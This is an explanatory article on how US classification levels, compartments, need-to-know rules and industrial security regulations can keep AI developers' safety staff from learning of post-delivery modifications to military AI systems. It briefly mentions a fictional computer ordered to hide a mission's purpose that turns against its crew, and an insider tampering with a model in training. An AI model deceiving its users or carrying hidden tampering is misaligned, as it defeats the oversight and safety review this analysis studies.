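# Security classification and safety review in defence AI contracts

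## Clearances, compartments and the people answerable for a military AI system

Governments use security classification to restrict information whose release could damage national security. A safety review of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is any check on whether it behaves acceptably, whether by the developer's own staff, a government tester, a lawyer or an outside evaluator. Defence contracts can involve both. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, a commercial AI model, since 2024, and the Pentagon now has agreements with several of the largest AI companies. Typically one company trains the model, another builds it into a military product, and analysts or soldiers use the product on a network closed to the public. Any of them may alter the system, and secrecy rules determine which of the others may be told. An access gap occurs when those rules prevent someone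 who is answerable for a system from knowing about a change to it.

### Levels, clearances and compartments

Presidents set American classification rules more often than Congress does, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) provides the basic framework. It grades information by the harm an official can reasonably expect from its disclosure: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. The official must be able to identify or describe that damage. Only the President, the Vice President, agency heads and certain designated officials may make the first decision to classify information. Everyone else who copies or summarises the material carries its markings over to the new document, so a test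 report that repeats Secret details from a mission plan is also Secret.

The order sets three conditions for reading a classified document, whatever its level. An agency must have found the person eligible, which is the clearance; the person must have signed a nondisclosure agreement; and whoever holds the information must separately decide that the person needs it for their work, which is the need-to-know. A Top Secret clearance therefore does not by itself give access to any particular Top Secret file. A researcher who helped to train a model and holds a clearance at the highest level may still learn nothing about its use in an operation if the officer in charge sees no reason to tell them. Companies need their own approval, a facility clearance, before they may hold classified material.

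Some information gets tighter protection than its classification level requires. A compartment is a subject area that only people on a named access list may see. A special access programme is a classified programme with even stricter controls and a shorter list. Under the Obama administration's order, only a handful of senior officials may create one, after finding that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the ordinary rules will not protect it. If a programme is "unacknowledged", its existence is also classified. Pentagon special access programmes can contain compartments, sub-compartments and projects, as the Federation of American Scientists (2013) noted, so a person with access to the programme may not have access to the part where a change takes place.

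Newcomers to a special access programme must be nominated to an approving office by someone already inside and must accept random polygraph tests, according to The War Zone's *Special Access Programs And The Pentagon's Ecosystem Of Secrecy*. A safety reviewer who does not know that a programme exists can hardly ask for a nomination. The article also cites a Pentagon training centre's figure that 75 to 80 per cent of the department's special access programmes are acquisition programmes. These include the development, testing and modification of new technology, which a safety reviewer would want to follow.

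### What secrecy protects

Need-to-know rules and compartments exist because vetting sometimes fails, and a trusted insider who turns out to be a spy or leaker can pass on only what he has been able to reach. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the wartime atomic bomb project, passed its designs to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb, in 1949, was a close copy of the American plutonium weapon. In 2022 and 2023 Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard technician with a Top Secret clearance, posted Pentagon documents to an online chat group, including assessments of Ukraine's shortage of air-defence missiles. The argument for limiting access applies to safety reviewers as much as to anyone else, because each additional reader adds risk.

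Technical information can leak as well as plans. The War Zone repeats a case from Pentagon security training, in which the Soviet Union used technical information about NASA's Space Shuttle carrier aircraft to develop its own, the Antonov An-225. The account comes from people who teach secrecy, and the An-225 was not a weapon, but it is easy to see how the information would have saved time and money. With AI, the worry extends to test results. Officials may classify "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems", and a list of the inputs that make a targeting model fail would fit that description well. An adversary would want the list, as a safety team does, because it shows where the model is weak.

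The Pentagon itself admits that secrecy also causes problems. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) describes a memorandum of 5 October 2026 in which Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg complained of incorrect classifications "trapping vital data in stovepipes" and ordered a trial of AI tools to manage classification. An Air Force notice in August had listed high error rates and frequent over-classification. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, agreed that over-classification was a real problem but warned that automation could produce mistakes faster. The 2009 order forbids officials to classify information in order to hide lawbreaking or inefficiency or to prevent embarrassment. It also invites authorised holders of information to challenge improper classification, but that excludes people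 who lack access to the information.

### From developer to military user

Claude's path to military users is the best documented of any AI model's, because its developer, Anthropic, sued the government. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes that path. Much of the account rests on Anthropic's own declarations, which the government did not rebut.

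Anthropic trains Claude, including the "Claude Gov" versions for national security customers, and holds a Top Secret facility clearance that took 18 months of vetting. It can change the model's behaviour through training until delivery. After that, it cannot patch the model like ordinary software and has to train a replacement. The developer is answerable for how the model behaves on delivery and for warning customers what the model cannot do reliably. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave such a warning when he told the Pentagon that Claude was not fit for lethal autonomous warfare.

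A cloud provider supplies the computers that run the model. It controls the machines, access to them and the version of the model they load, and it is answerable for the security of all three. It also takes part in testing each new Claude model before operational use, but it is not answerable for whether the model gives good military advice.

The integrator, the contractor that builds the model into a military system, has far more influence over what a user sees than the model's developer does. Palantir is the integrator for Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's platform for combining intelligence data and helping to find targets. An integrator writes the model's standing instructions, connects it to databases and other software, and can swap one model for another. It answers to the Pentagon for a working product. The developer may have no direct dealings with the military unit. Anthropic's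 part in deployment, for example, ended when it handed the model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor.

The Pentagon evaluates the model before it goes live on a classified network, a government-approved system separate from the public internet. Testers give the model prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with baselines and human answers. Anthropic does not perform or supervise this evaluation. At this stage, responsibility passes to the officials who approve the system, and they can impose their own settings or reject it.

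The last party is the military user, who supplies the questions and much of the data, and who can put the system to a new purpose without changing its code. Commanders remain answerable for what their forces do with the system's answers. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that US Central Command used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in a strike that killed 120 schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

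Real deployments are less orderly than this sequence. The Intercept obtained, through a lawsuit, an OpenAI contract amendment dated 27 February 2026. Under the amendment, the company's engineers work inside the military and may go to combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations. A developer's employee can therefore help set up a system on the user's side, away from the colleagues who reviewed the model.

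### What can change, and who checks

A modification is any change to a delivered system that can alter its behaviour. Some modifications change the model, but most change other parts of the system.

| Modification | What it alters | Who can usually make it |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining, including fine-tuning (further training on new examples) | The model itself | The developer; also the integrator or government if they hold the model and the rights to train it |
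| Replacement | Which model answers | Integrator or government |
| New instructions | The standing text that guides every answer | Integrator or government administrators |
| Changed filters | Which requests and answers the software blocks or records | The developer before delivery, the operator afterwards |
| New tools | What the model can do, such as search a database or run code | Integrator or government |
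| New data | The documents and sensor feeds it draws on | Integrator or military user |
| New use | The task and the cost of an error | Military user |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that deployed Claude models are "static", meaning that they do not change on their own. This concerns the first row of the table. An unchanged model can still behave quite differently with new instructions or a new tool, and according to the court record, the risks grow when a model acts with little human supervision.

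Most modifications have legitimate purposes. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude was refusing some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix this. A similar change can be more troubling in a military setting. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates" on national security work. OpenAI and the Pentagon say this was a draft and the signed contract has no such clause, although a government lawyer had at first confirmed the document as the final version. Even if it was only a draft, it shows that the Pentagon considered this kind of modification.

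Several groups carry out safety reviews, and they look for different things. Developers evaluate a model before release, partly by red-teaming, which means trying to make it misbehave. Government testers measure its performance on military tasks, and operational testers try the finished product in conditions close to those in the field. Lawyers judge whether an intended use is legal. Outside evaluators can repeat or dispute all of this work if they are given access. Monitoring after deployment is the only continuous check.

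Security approvals sound like safety reviews but are separate from them. In June 2025 Claude gained the highest federal cloud certifications for unclassified work. These certifications concern data protection, and a model that leaks no data can still misidentify a building.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how thorough the behavioural tests were. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that officials should have explained more clearly how they would work with the four companies that won contracts in 2025 to understand their testing and red-teaming. In DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued that proper testing takes significantly longer than those contracts allowed.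 She also noted that the Pentagon had cut its operational test office in half. Her point about time is more important because most reviews happen before deployment, while a system's instructions, tools, data and uses can change at any time afterwards.

### The contracts since July 2025

The main dates are these.

- 14 July 2025: the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, CDAO (2025), announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The companies were to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting".
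- 9 January 2026: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include a clause allowing "any lawful use".
- 27 February 2026: OpenAI signed the amendment that took its models onto classified networks, and Google and xAI soon reached similar agreements. Anthropic had refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On the same day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and in early March Hegseth formally designated it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of sensitive military purchasing.
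- 1 May 2026: in the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the Pentagon, using the name it adopted in 2025, announced deals with SpaceX (by then the owner of xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Breaking Defense (2026) listed seven firms in the morning's release, with Oracle joining later in the day. The agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7, the Pentagon's labels for classified cloud environments, according to the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026).

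The models in use have changed further since. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI portal, on 31 August. Ten days later, Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of classified work had already moved off Anthropic's models, and that all of the Maven work had switched months before (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). This is a very large-scale example of the "replacement" row of the table, since tests of Claude inside Maven are no evidence of how its successors behave there.

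A California judge struck down one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk on 27 August. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation, made under a different statute, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

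A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would require companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more to report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours (Vincent, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, 8 October 2026). They would also have to report material vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days of finding that the problem is material. A developer whose model the military had modified would learn nothing from these reports, because they would go from the company to the Pentagon.

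## How an access rule hides a change from the person answerable for it

An access gap can arise even when everyone obeys the secrecy rules, as a mathematical version of those rules shows. Bell and LaPadula (1973), two researchers at the MITRE Corporation, wrote it for the US Air Force in *Secure Computer Systems*. They wanted to prove that a computer holding files at several classification levels would never show one to the wrong person. McLean (1987), a critic of their model, still called it the most widely accepted basis for verifying that a system was secure.

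### Rules for reading and writing

The model gives every person and every item a label, which consists of a classification level and a set of compartments. A person may read an item only if two conditions hold:

- the person's level is at least as high as the item's;
- the person's compartments include all of the item's.

A person with level L and compartments C may read an item with level l and compartments c only if L ≥ l and C ⊇ c. A high level cannot make up for a missing compartment, so someone with a Top Secret clearance and no compartments may not read a Secret file in a compartment called Strike. The model also has a table of individual permissions, the equivalent of need-to-know decisions, which can withhold a single file from someone whose level and compartments would be sufficient.

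Bell and LaPadula proved that if a system starts with no improper access, and every new access passes the two tests, no improper access will ever occur. Their first proof assumed that labels never change. A second proof allowed a person to rise in level or gain compartments, and an item to fall in level or lose compartments. All four changes widen access, so any of them could help close an access gap, but the model doesn't require anyone to make them. Bell and LaPadula noticed that a system could satisfy their theorem without ever letting users get at information. A computer that refuses every request is secure by their definition. The model treats only improper access as a failure, and it doesn't represent who is answerable for what.

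A rule about reading is not enough, because a program with a secret file open could copy its contents into a less secret one. Bell (1974) explains in *Secure Computer Systems*, a later volume of the same series, that the second file's label would then no longer match its contents, and the computer would lose control over who could read them. A bug could cause this as easily as a spy. The model therefore lets a program write to a file only if that file's label is at least as high as those of all the files the program has open for reading, and includes all their compartments. Computer scientists call this rule "no write down". Bell exempted "trustworthy" programs, meaning those that someone has shown will not mix secrets into files with lower labels.

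### Four people and three modifications

In a hypothetical case, a company's AI model runs inside a military system with two compartments: Sensors, for data from secret sensors, and Strike, for planning attacks. Four people share responsibility for it.

| Person | Label | Answerable for |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety lead | Secret, no compartments | How the model behaves, and warning the customer what it cannot do reliably |
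| Cleared company engineer | Top Secret, Sensors | Connecting the model to other software correctly |
| Government tester | Top Secret, Strike | Whether the complete system is safe for its military tasks |
| Programme manager | Top Secret, Sensors and Strike | The system as a whole |

After delivery, the integrator loosens a filter, so the model answers questions about explosives that it used to refuse. The engineer connects the model to a database of sensor readings. A military unit begins to use the model's answers to rank sites for attack.

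| Modification | Label | Who may know | Who is answerable | Answerable but may not know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser filter | Secret, no compartments | All four | Safety lead, tester, manager | Nobody |
| Sensor database | Top Secret, Sensors | Engineer, manager | All four | Safety lead, tester |
| Ranking sites for attack | Secret, Strike | Tester, manager | Safety lead, tester, manager | Safety lead |

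Access requires the right compartments as well as a high enough clearance, so the engineer may not know of the site rankings despite holding a clearance above their label. For the same reason, raising the safety lead's clearance to Top Secret would not change any entry in the table.

Suppose the engineer finds that when the sensor database is slow to respond, the model fills in an old position and presents it as current. The cause lies in the model's training, so only the developer can fix it properly, and the safety lead would order the work. But the engineer's report describes sensor readings and carries their label, Top Secret and Sensors, so the safety lead is not allowed to read it. The writing rule also stops the engineer from emailing the lead's Secret inbox while the sensor records are open.

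The engineer could close the records, log in again at Secret and type out the fault from memory. Bell's rules would let that message through, because they check only what a program has open at the time. Bell and LaPadula claimed security only inside the computer, which excludes the engineer's memory. But under the Obama administration's 2009 order, contractors who knowingly or negligently disclose classified information to an unauthorised person can lose their access to it, among other penalties. The safety lead is an unauthorised person for this purpose, even if the lead works for the same employer as the engineer and knows the model better than anyone.

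Information can travel more easily in the other direction. The access model allows the safety lead to add a note to a higher-labelled file that they cannot read, and they could use the note to ask whether anyone has seen the AI model report old data as new. But any answer that drew on the sensor records would be labelled too high for the safety lead to read. The engineer is allowed to tell the programme manager about the fault, but the manager is not allowed to tell the safety lead either. Before the safety lead could be told, somebody would have to write a version without the secrets, and somebody with authority over the information would have to approve it.

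### Changes that are dangerous only in combination

The fault may look minor to the engineer, who has no access to Strike and might assume that analysts use the system to draw maps. The tester knows that a unit is ranking sites for attack, but does not know about the sensor database, so has no reason to test what happens when the database is slow. Together the two modifications could lead the system to recommend an attack on a place that an enemy vehicle left an hour ago. A document describing both would have to be classified at the higher of the two levels and restricted to people with access to both compartments. Only the programme manager could read it, and programme managers do not usually analyse how models fail.

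A reviewer with access to half of the compartments misses far more than half of the combinations of modifications. Suppose a system has ten compartments with one modification in each, giving 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 pairs of modifications. A reviewer cleared for five compartments can examine both members of only 5 × 4 ÷ 2 = 10 pairs, or 22 per cent. If a fault requires three modifications, the same reviewer can examine only 10 of the 120 possible combinations, or about 8 per cent. Even a reviewer cleared for nine of the ten compartments would miss a fifth of the pairs.

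If a second reviewer is added and each takes five of the ten compartments, the two can together see every modification, but they cover only 20 of the 45 pairs of compartments. The other 25 pairs are split between the reviewers. Covering all 45 would take at least six reviewers with overlapping sets of five compartments, and each reviewer would add to the risk of a leak.

The count assumes that each compartment contains exactly one modification, that every pair is equally likely to interact, and that a reviewer must read about both modifications to find the problem. It also assumes that the reviewer's clearance level is always high enough and that nobody passes findings between compartments. If the compartments cover separate products with no shared parts, most pairs cannot interact, and 22 per cent is too pessimistic. A tester may also see the complete system misbehave without knowing why,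 if the test happens to reproduce the right conditions. But if the most heavily protected modifications are also the ones that interact most, the reviewer's real coverage will be worse than 22 per cent. The figure measures how many pairs a reviewer can examine, not how many are dangerous.

A complete list of modifications would help, even without much detail. But the Obama administration's order allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal a further connection that meets the standard for secrecy. A full change log could therefore be classified even if no single entry was.

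### Four causes of an access gap

In the example, the safety lead's ignorance has more than one cause, and a remedy for one can leave the others in place.

The first is having no clearance, or one that is too low. Vetting can correct this, but the order requires agencies to establish that someone needs access to classified information before they start the clearance process, so a developer cannot have its whole safety team vetted in case a problem comes up later.

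A person with a clearance may still have no need-to-know. The order defines need-to-know as a decision within the executive branch that the recipient needs specific information to carry out, or help with, a "lawful and authorized governmental function". Neither a company's safety policy nor its wish to warn customers about a fault meets that definition by itself. An official could reasonably decide that checking a military model helps the government do its work, but the company's safety lead has no say in that decision.

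Some people who would qualify for access don't know there is anything to ask for. Bell gives the example of a file whose name is secret. A directory lists the names of its files, so an unclassified directory would reveal the name, and the directory has to be secret too. Bell also concluded that a file's label should be at least as high as its directory's, because people without access to the directory could not reach the file anyway. A harmless note about a software update therefore becomes Top Secret if someone creates it in a Top Secret directory. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two*, officials secretly order a spaceship's computer to hide the mission's purpose from the crew, and do not tell the computer's designer. He has to work out afterwards why it turned against the crew.

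Finally, a person who knows about a problem may not have permission to pass it on, as with the engineer in the example. This can happen even when the intended recipient has the right clearance and a need-to-know. Under the order, an agency may normally share another agency's classified information with anyone who meets the conditions for access, but the agency that produced the information can mark it as requiring prior approval. The order treats the whole Pentagon as a single agency for most purposes, so this obstacle is most likely when information passes between the Pentagon and another department.

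Lack of notice is probably the most dangerous of the four for a safety review, because a reviewer who has never heard of the modification will approve the system in good faith, and others will rely on that approval. Reviewers who are refused a file at least know that the review is incomplete, and can say so or decline to approve the system.

### What the classification order forbids

The 2009 order was still in force on 17 August 2026, when the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the classification system, cited it as the authority for issuing new appeal procedures (ISOO 2026). A month later, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* argued that Congress should set classification rules itself instead of leaving almost all of them to presidents.

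The order's ban on using secrecy to hide lawbreaking also covers "administrative error", which could include a badly made modification. Officials who knowingly or negligently classify information in breach of the order can face a reprimand, suspension without pay or removal. The Reagan administration's 1982 order on national security information contained the ban in almost the same words.

But the ban applies only when officials classify something in order to conceal an error. An official who classifies a fault in a targeting model because an enemy could exploit it has acted properly, even if the secrecy also saves the programme from embarrassment. In many cases nobody considers the purpose, because most classification decisions are derivative, meaning that staff carry an existing label over to new material. In 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, agencies reported 49 million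 derivative decisions and 58,501 original ones, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. An engineer who copies the Sensors label onto a fault report is following instructions and has nothing to hide, but the label still shuts out the safety lead.

A colleague with access could challenge the label on the safety lead's behalf. The order provides for an impartial review of such challenges, protection from retribution for those who bring them, and appeal to an interagency panel. ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) describes these challenges as "an internal mechanism", in contrast to the requests that members of the public can make. The reviewers would consider whether the information deserves its classification. If it does, the label stays, no matter how much the safety lead needs the information. The lead could not enforce the order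 in court either, because it states that it creates no rights against the government.

The order's most useful provision for safety applies in emergencies. When there is an imminent threat to life, an agency head or their designee may disclose classified information to people who would otherwise be ineligible to receive it. An official could use this power to call the safety lead while a system was misidentifying targets, but would have to recognise that the model was at fault and know that the lead could help. A fault that has not yet hurt anyone might not count as an imminent threat. For ordinary documents, the order requires staff to put small amounts of classified material in a separate annex "whenever practicable", so that the rest can circulate more widely.

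A version of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Classification prohibitions* for nuclear information forbids officials from using classification to withhold information that concerns only the physical environment or the health and safety of workers and the public. The 2009 order has no such explicit clause. Adding one would probably not help the safety lead much, because a report on a faulty targeting model also concerns how well a weapon works.

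## Who inside a company may be told

American companies that do classified work follow the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), which is far more detailed than the 2009 order. It is usually called Part 117, after its number in the Code of Federal Regulations. It applies to AI developers and integrators as it does to shipbuilders, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) oversees compliance for most Pentagon contracts. The rules exist to prevent leaks, but they also determine which directors, managers and researchers could learn that someone had modified their company's product.

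### Clearing the company

A company cannot apply for its own facility clearance. A government contracting office or a cleared contractor must sponsor it, and can do so only when a contract or bid requires access to classified information. An integrator could therefore sponsor the developer whose model it uses. DCSA then checks, among other things, that the company is organised under American law, operates in the United States, has a record of lawful conduct and has enough cleared staff to run a security programme. Until DCSA approves the company, none of its employees may receive classified information through it, even if they hold clearances from an earlier job.

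A company with a Secret facility clearance cannot give its employees Top Secret information, even if they personally hold Top Secret clearances. A company also needs separate approval to store classified material. A developer without storage approval can send cleared engineers to read documents at a military site, but they cannot bring the documents back to the office where the safety team works.

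DCSA processes a parent company and its subsidiary separately for clearance, and may decide that the parent needs none. A developer that puts its military work in a cleared subsidiary could then leave the parent, and any safety researchers who work there, outside the clearance system.

### Clearing or excluding the leadership

Three company officials must be cleared to the same level as the company itself. The senior management official has ultimate authority over the facility's operations, the facility security officer manages the protection of classified information, and the insider threat official looks for employees who might leak information or do harm. One person may hold more than one of these posts. The officials must be American citizens unless there are exceptional circumstances.

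The Code of Federal Regulations requires the senior management official to "remain fully informed of the facility's classified operations". This covers the company's own classified work but not what the military does with a delivered model. None of the three officials has to know how AI models fail.

Directors, majority shareholders and anyone else with influence over the company's management or its classified contracts go on a list of "key management personnel". DCSA can require each of them to get a clearance or let the company formally exclude them from classified information. To exclude a director, the board passes a resolution stating that the person does not need and will not have classified information, and sends DCSA a copy. Another version of the resolution allows a director to see Secret material but not Top Secret.

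Exclusion is convenient for almost everyone, because boards include investors and academics who have no reason to read military plans, and without this option a single director who failed vetting could delay a contract. However, the resolution must also state that the excluded person cannot "adversely affect the organization's policies or practices in the performance of classified contracts". A board can easily affirm this of a retired professor who attends four meetings a year, but less easily of someone on a safety committee with the power to stop a release, because stopping one might well disrupt a classified contract.

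Part 117 leaves open whether preventing an unsafe deployment would count as an adverse effect. If DCSA thought it did, the company would have to get clearances for the committee's members or exclude classified contracts from the committee's remit. Excluding the contracts would be much quicker, but the committee would then not oversee the deployments where mistakes could be most serious.

A new chief executive can start work before vetting is complete. The board may temporarily exclude the executive from access to classified information, as long as a cleared employee can carry out the executive's security duties in the meantime. During the exclusion, the executive can have full authority over a classified contract without being allowed to read it. The standard wording for a temporary exclusion omits the statement about adverse influence.

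Excluded directors do receive some information. Every year the senior management official must certify that the company has inspected its own security programme and has briefed the other key management personnel on the results. The inspection covers how well the company protects secrets, so a director could attend every briefing without learning anything about how the company's model behaves in a classified system.

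### Foreign owners

A company may be refused a clearance or lose one if a foreign owner, lender or customer could use its influence to gain access to classified information or disrupt a classified contract. The Code of Federal Regulations defines a "foreign interest" to include any individual who is not an American citizen or national, so a foreign founder with a large stake counts, as does a foreign government. The company must disclose such links on a standard form, and DCSA decides how to address them. The usual measures for foreign ownership depend on how much power the owner has.

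| Foreign owner's position | Measure that may be enough | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Too few votes to put anyone on the board | Board resolution | The board certifies every year that the owner has no access to classified information |
| A right to a board seat, without control | Security control agreement | At least one cleared American joins the board as an outside director; the company's own access has no extra limits |
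| Effective control | Special security agreement | The owner keeps a minority voice on the board; Top Secret and other highly protected information usually requires a separate finding that access serves the national interest |
| Effective control, but the owner hands over its votes | Voting trust or proxy agreement | Cleared Americans vote the shares; the company's own access has no extra limits |

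Every measure in the table except the board resolution also requires a permanent "government security committee" of cleared directors, which ensures that the company protects classified information. The company must also write a technology control plan, which can include separate work areas, special badges and escorts to keep non-citizen staff and visitors away from information they may not see. An electronic communications plan separates the company's networks from the foreign owner's. Part 117 therefore already requires some companies to maintain a committee of cleared directors, though that committee oversees secrecy rather than product safety.

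Little is publicly known about how these rules apply to AI developers. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), from its lawsuit against the Pentagon, lists Google and Amazon Web Services, both American, as the only publicly held companies that own 10 per cent or more of its stock. The disclosure does not cover private or state-backed investors, so it does not show how much of the company is foreign-owned.

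### Researchers, consultants and non-citizens

To receive classified information, an employee of a cleared company needs a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need-to-know, as under the 2009 order. Part 117 is more specific about need-to-know and requires that the employee need the information for tasks "essential to the fulfillment of a classified contract or program". Whoever holds the information decides whether the employee meets this test, and in everyday work that may be a colleague at the same company.

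A safety team's access therefore depends heavily on the wording of the contract. A cleared safety researcher has a good claim to see reports of the model's faults if the contract pays the developer to monitor it after delivery, but may have no claim if the contract pays only for delivery. For special access programmes and intelligence compartments, the company's view counts for less because a government official must grant access.

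Companies must also keep clearance requests to a minimum and may not stockpile a "cache" of cleared employees. But an employee whose access ended only because a project ended can usually regain it without another investigation, provided they have stayed with the company and no new adverse information has emerged. DCSA can also grant temporary eligibility, normally for up to a year, while it finishes vetting. A company could use both rules to bring a former project member back quickly when a problem with a model arises.

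Self-employed outside evaluators can qualify as consultants. For security purposes they count as employees of the company that hires them, and they may use classified information only on its premises or on authorised visits. This might be awkward for an evaluator who wants to publish an independent judgement of a developer's model.

The rules are strictest for people who are not US citizens. Companies must make every effort to keep them out of jobs that may require classified information. In rare cases, DCSA may grant a non-citizen a limited access authorisation. The person must have unusual skills that a particular contract urgently needs, no suitable American may be readily available, and a senior official at the contracting agency must approve. The authorisation covers information only up to Secret, and excludes all intelligence information and anything the government has not cleared for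 release to the person's home country. These rules also apply to permanent residents of the United States.

This affects a large part of the AI workforce. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. The share who could not get a clearance is smaller, since the figure includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied abroad. No company publishes its own numbers.

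### What an employee promises

An employee signs the nondisclosure agreement with the US government, not with the employer. An engineer who learns of a classified modification must therefore keep it even from the company's chief executive if the executive has no access. Part 117 requires a company that finds a leak to tell the government who was mainly responsible and how they were disciplined. It requires no equivalent report about an engineer who stays silent about a fault when they could lawfully have told the safety team. An engineer who is unsure whether a colleague may be told something therefore has good reason to say nothing.

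Federal agencies run hotlines where contractors' staff can report security irregularities without fear of reprisal. An engineer could use one, but the report would go to the agency, which might not pass it to anyone who understands the model.

### A safety committee of five

Suppose an AI company has a five-member safety committee that can stop a release by majority vote. The company has a Top Secret facility clearance. An engineer at a military site reports, in a Top Secret document, that a modification has made the model unreliable.

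| Committee member | Status under Part 117 | May read the report? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside director, American | Formally excluded by the board | No |
| Chief executive, American | Senior management official, Top Secret clearance | Yes, with a need-to-know |
| Head of government sales, American | Top Secret clearance | Yes, with a need-to-know |
| Lead safety researcher, Canadian, permanent US resident | Could at best get limited access to Secret information | No |
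| Head of model testing, Chinese citizen | Limited access very unlikely | No |

Only two of the committee's five members can read the report, and the committee needs three votes to act. The two could ask the others to trust them, which would work if the members know each other well and the two want to stop the release. But these two, who have clearances because they work on the contract, have the most to lose commercially if it fails. The outside director, who was chosen because she doesn't work on the contract, can't read the report. The head of model testing is probably best placed to explain the fault but is the least likely to hear about it.

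If the report were only Secret, the Canadian researcher might eventually get access and provide the third informed vote. DCSA would first have to agree that the contract urgently needed the researcher's skills and that no American could do the job. The company could also ask the agency for help, since Part 117 lets agencies share their own classified information with individuals they choose. Either way, someone would have to describe the problem to an official before the committee could study it.

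### The argument over Anthropic's foreign staff

During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026, the government argued that the company's foreign employees were a security risk. JBizNews' *Anthropic Faces Pentagon Scrutiny Over Foreign Workforce Risks* quotes a court declaration by Under Secretary Emil Michael that Anthropic employs "a large number of foreign nationals", many of them from China, to build and support its models. Michael warned that it would be dangerous if those employees complied with China's National Intelligence Law, which requires Chinese citizens to assist the state's intelligence work. Anthropic replied that its personnel on this work had been vetted.

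The public evidence for that reply mostly concerns the company. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that DCSA had granted Anthropic its facility clearance when the disputed limits on military use were already in place, and that the Pentagon had identified no supply chain risk from the company before 2 March 2026. A facility clearance requires vetted officials and enough cleared staff. It does not show that everyone who trained the model had been vetted in the same way. Part 117 would not require this, because it restricts access to classified information, not work on unclassified products. For example, a Chinese citizen can help train a commercial model that the company later adapts for military use.

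Michael's worry and Anthropic's reply may therefore both be justified. An employee who tampered with a model during training would not need to see any secrets, so vetting staff on the classified side would not catch them. Testing the model before use might, depending on how well they hid the change. But Michael weakened his argument by accepting that other AI companies working with the Pentagon may have similar risks. He said their security practices and record of responsible behaviour reduced the danger, whereas Anthropic's leadership had shown it could not be trusted. The District Court found that, by August, "trust" was the only factor unique to Anthropic on which the government still relied. Foreign staff are a real security concern across the industry, so they do not explain why the government singled out Anthropic.

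Export controls could restrict foreign researchers even when the work is not classified. The Miami Herald reported on a letter in which the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it would need a licence for an export, including a transfer to a foreign national inside the United States. Export control specialists questioned how this would work, because companies usually give customers remote access to a model and do not export the model itself. Just Security favours technology control plans with vetting based on the risk of each job, which would let companies keep most foreign researchers. Barring them from all military work would reduce the risk of espionage, but it would also prevent some of the people who know a model best from learning how it had failed in use.

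### Google's "Classified Team"

Other countries have secrecy rules too, and these can keep information from an American company's headquarters. Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government under a contract called Project Nimbus. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn't Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* describes two internal Google reports, one from about three months before the company won the contract in 2021 and one from afterwards.

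Both reports describe a Classified Team inside Google of Israeli employees with security clearances. Its members would receive information from Israel "that cannot be shared with [Google]". They would also train with Israeli security agencies and take part in joint drills based on specific threats. The first report notes that Google's cloud business had no such arrangement with any other country.

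American rules require something similar of foreign-owned defence contractors. If a French company owns an American contractor, Part 117 can oblige the contractor to keep its classified work, and some of its email, from its French parent. Israel had the same reason to keep its secrets from Google's headquarters in California. The arrangement is unusual for Google but would be familiar to security officers at foreign-owned arms manufacturers.

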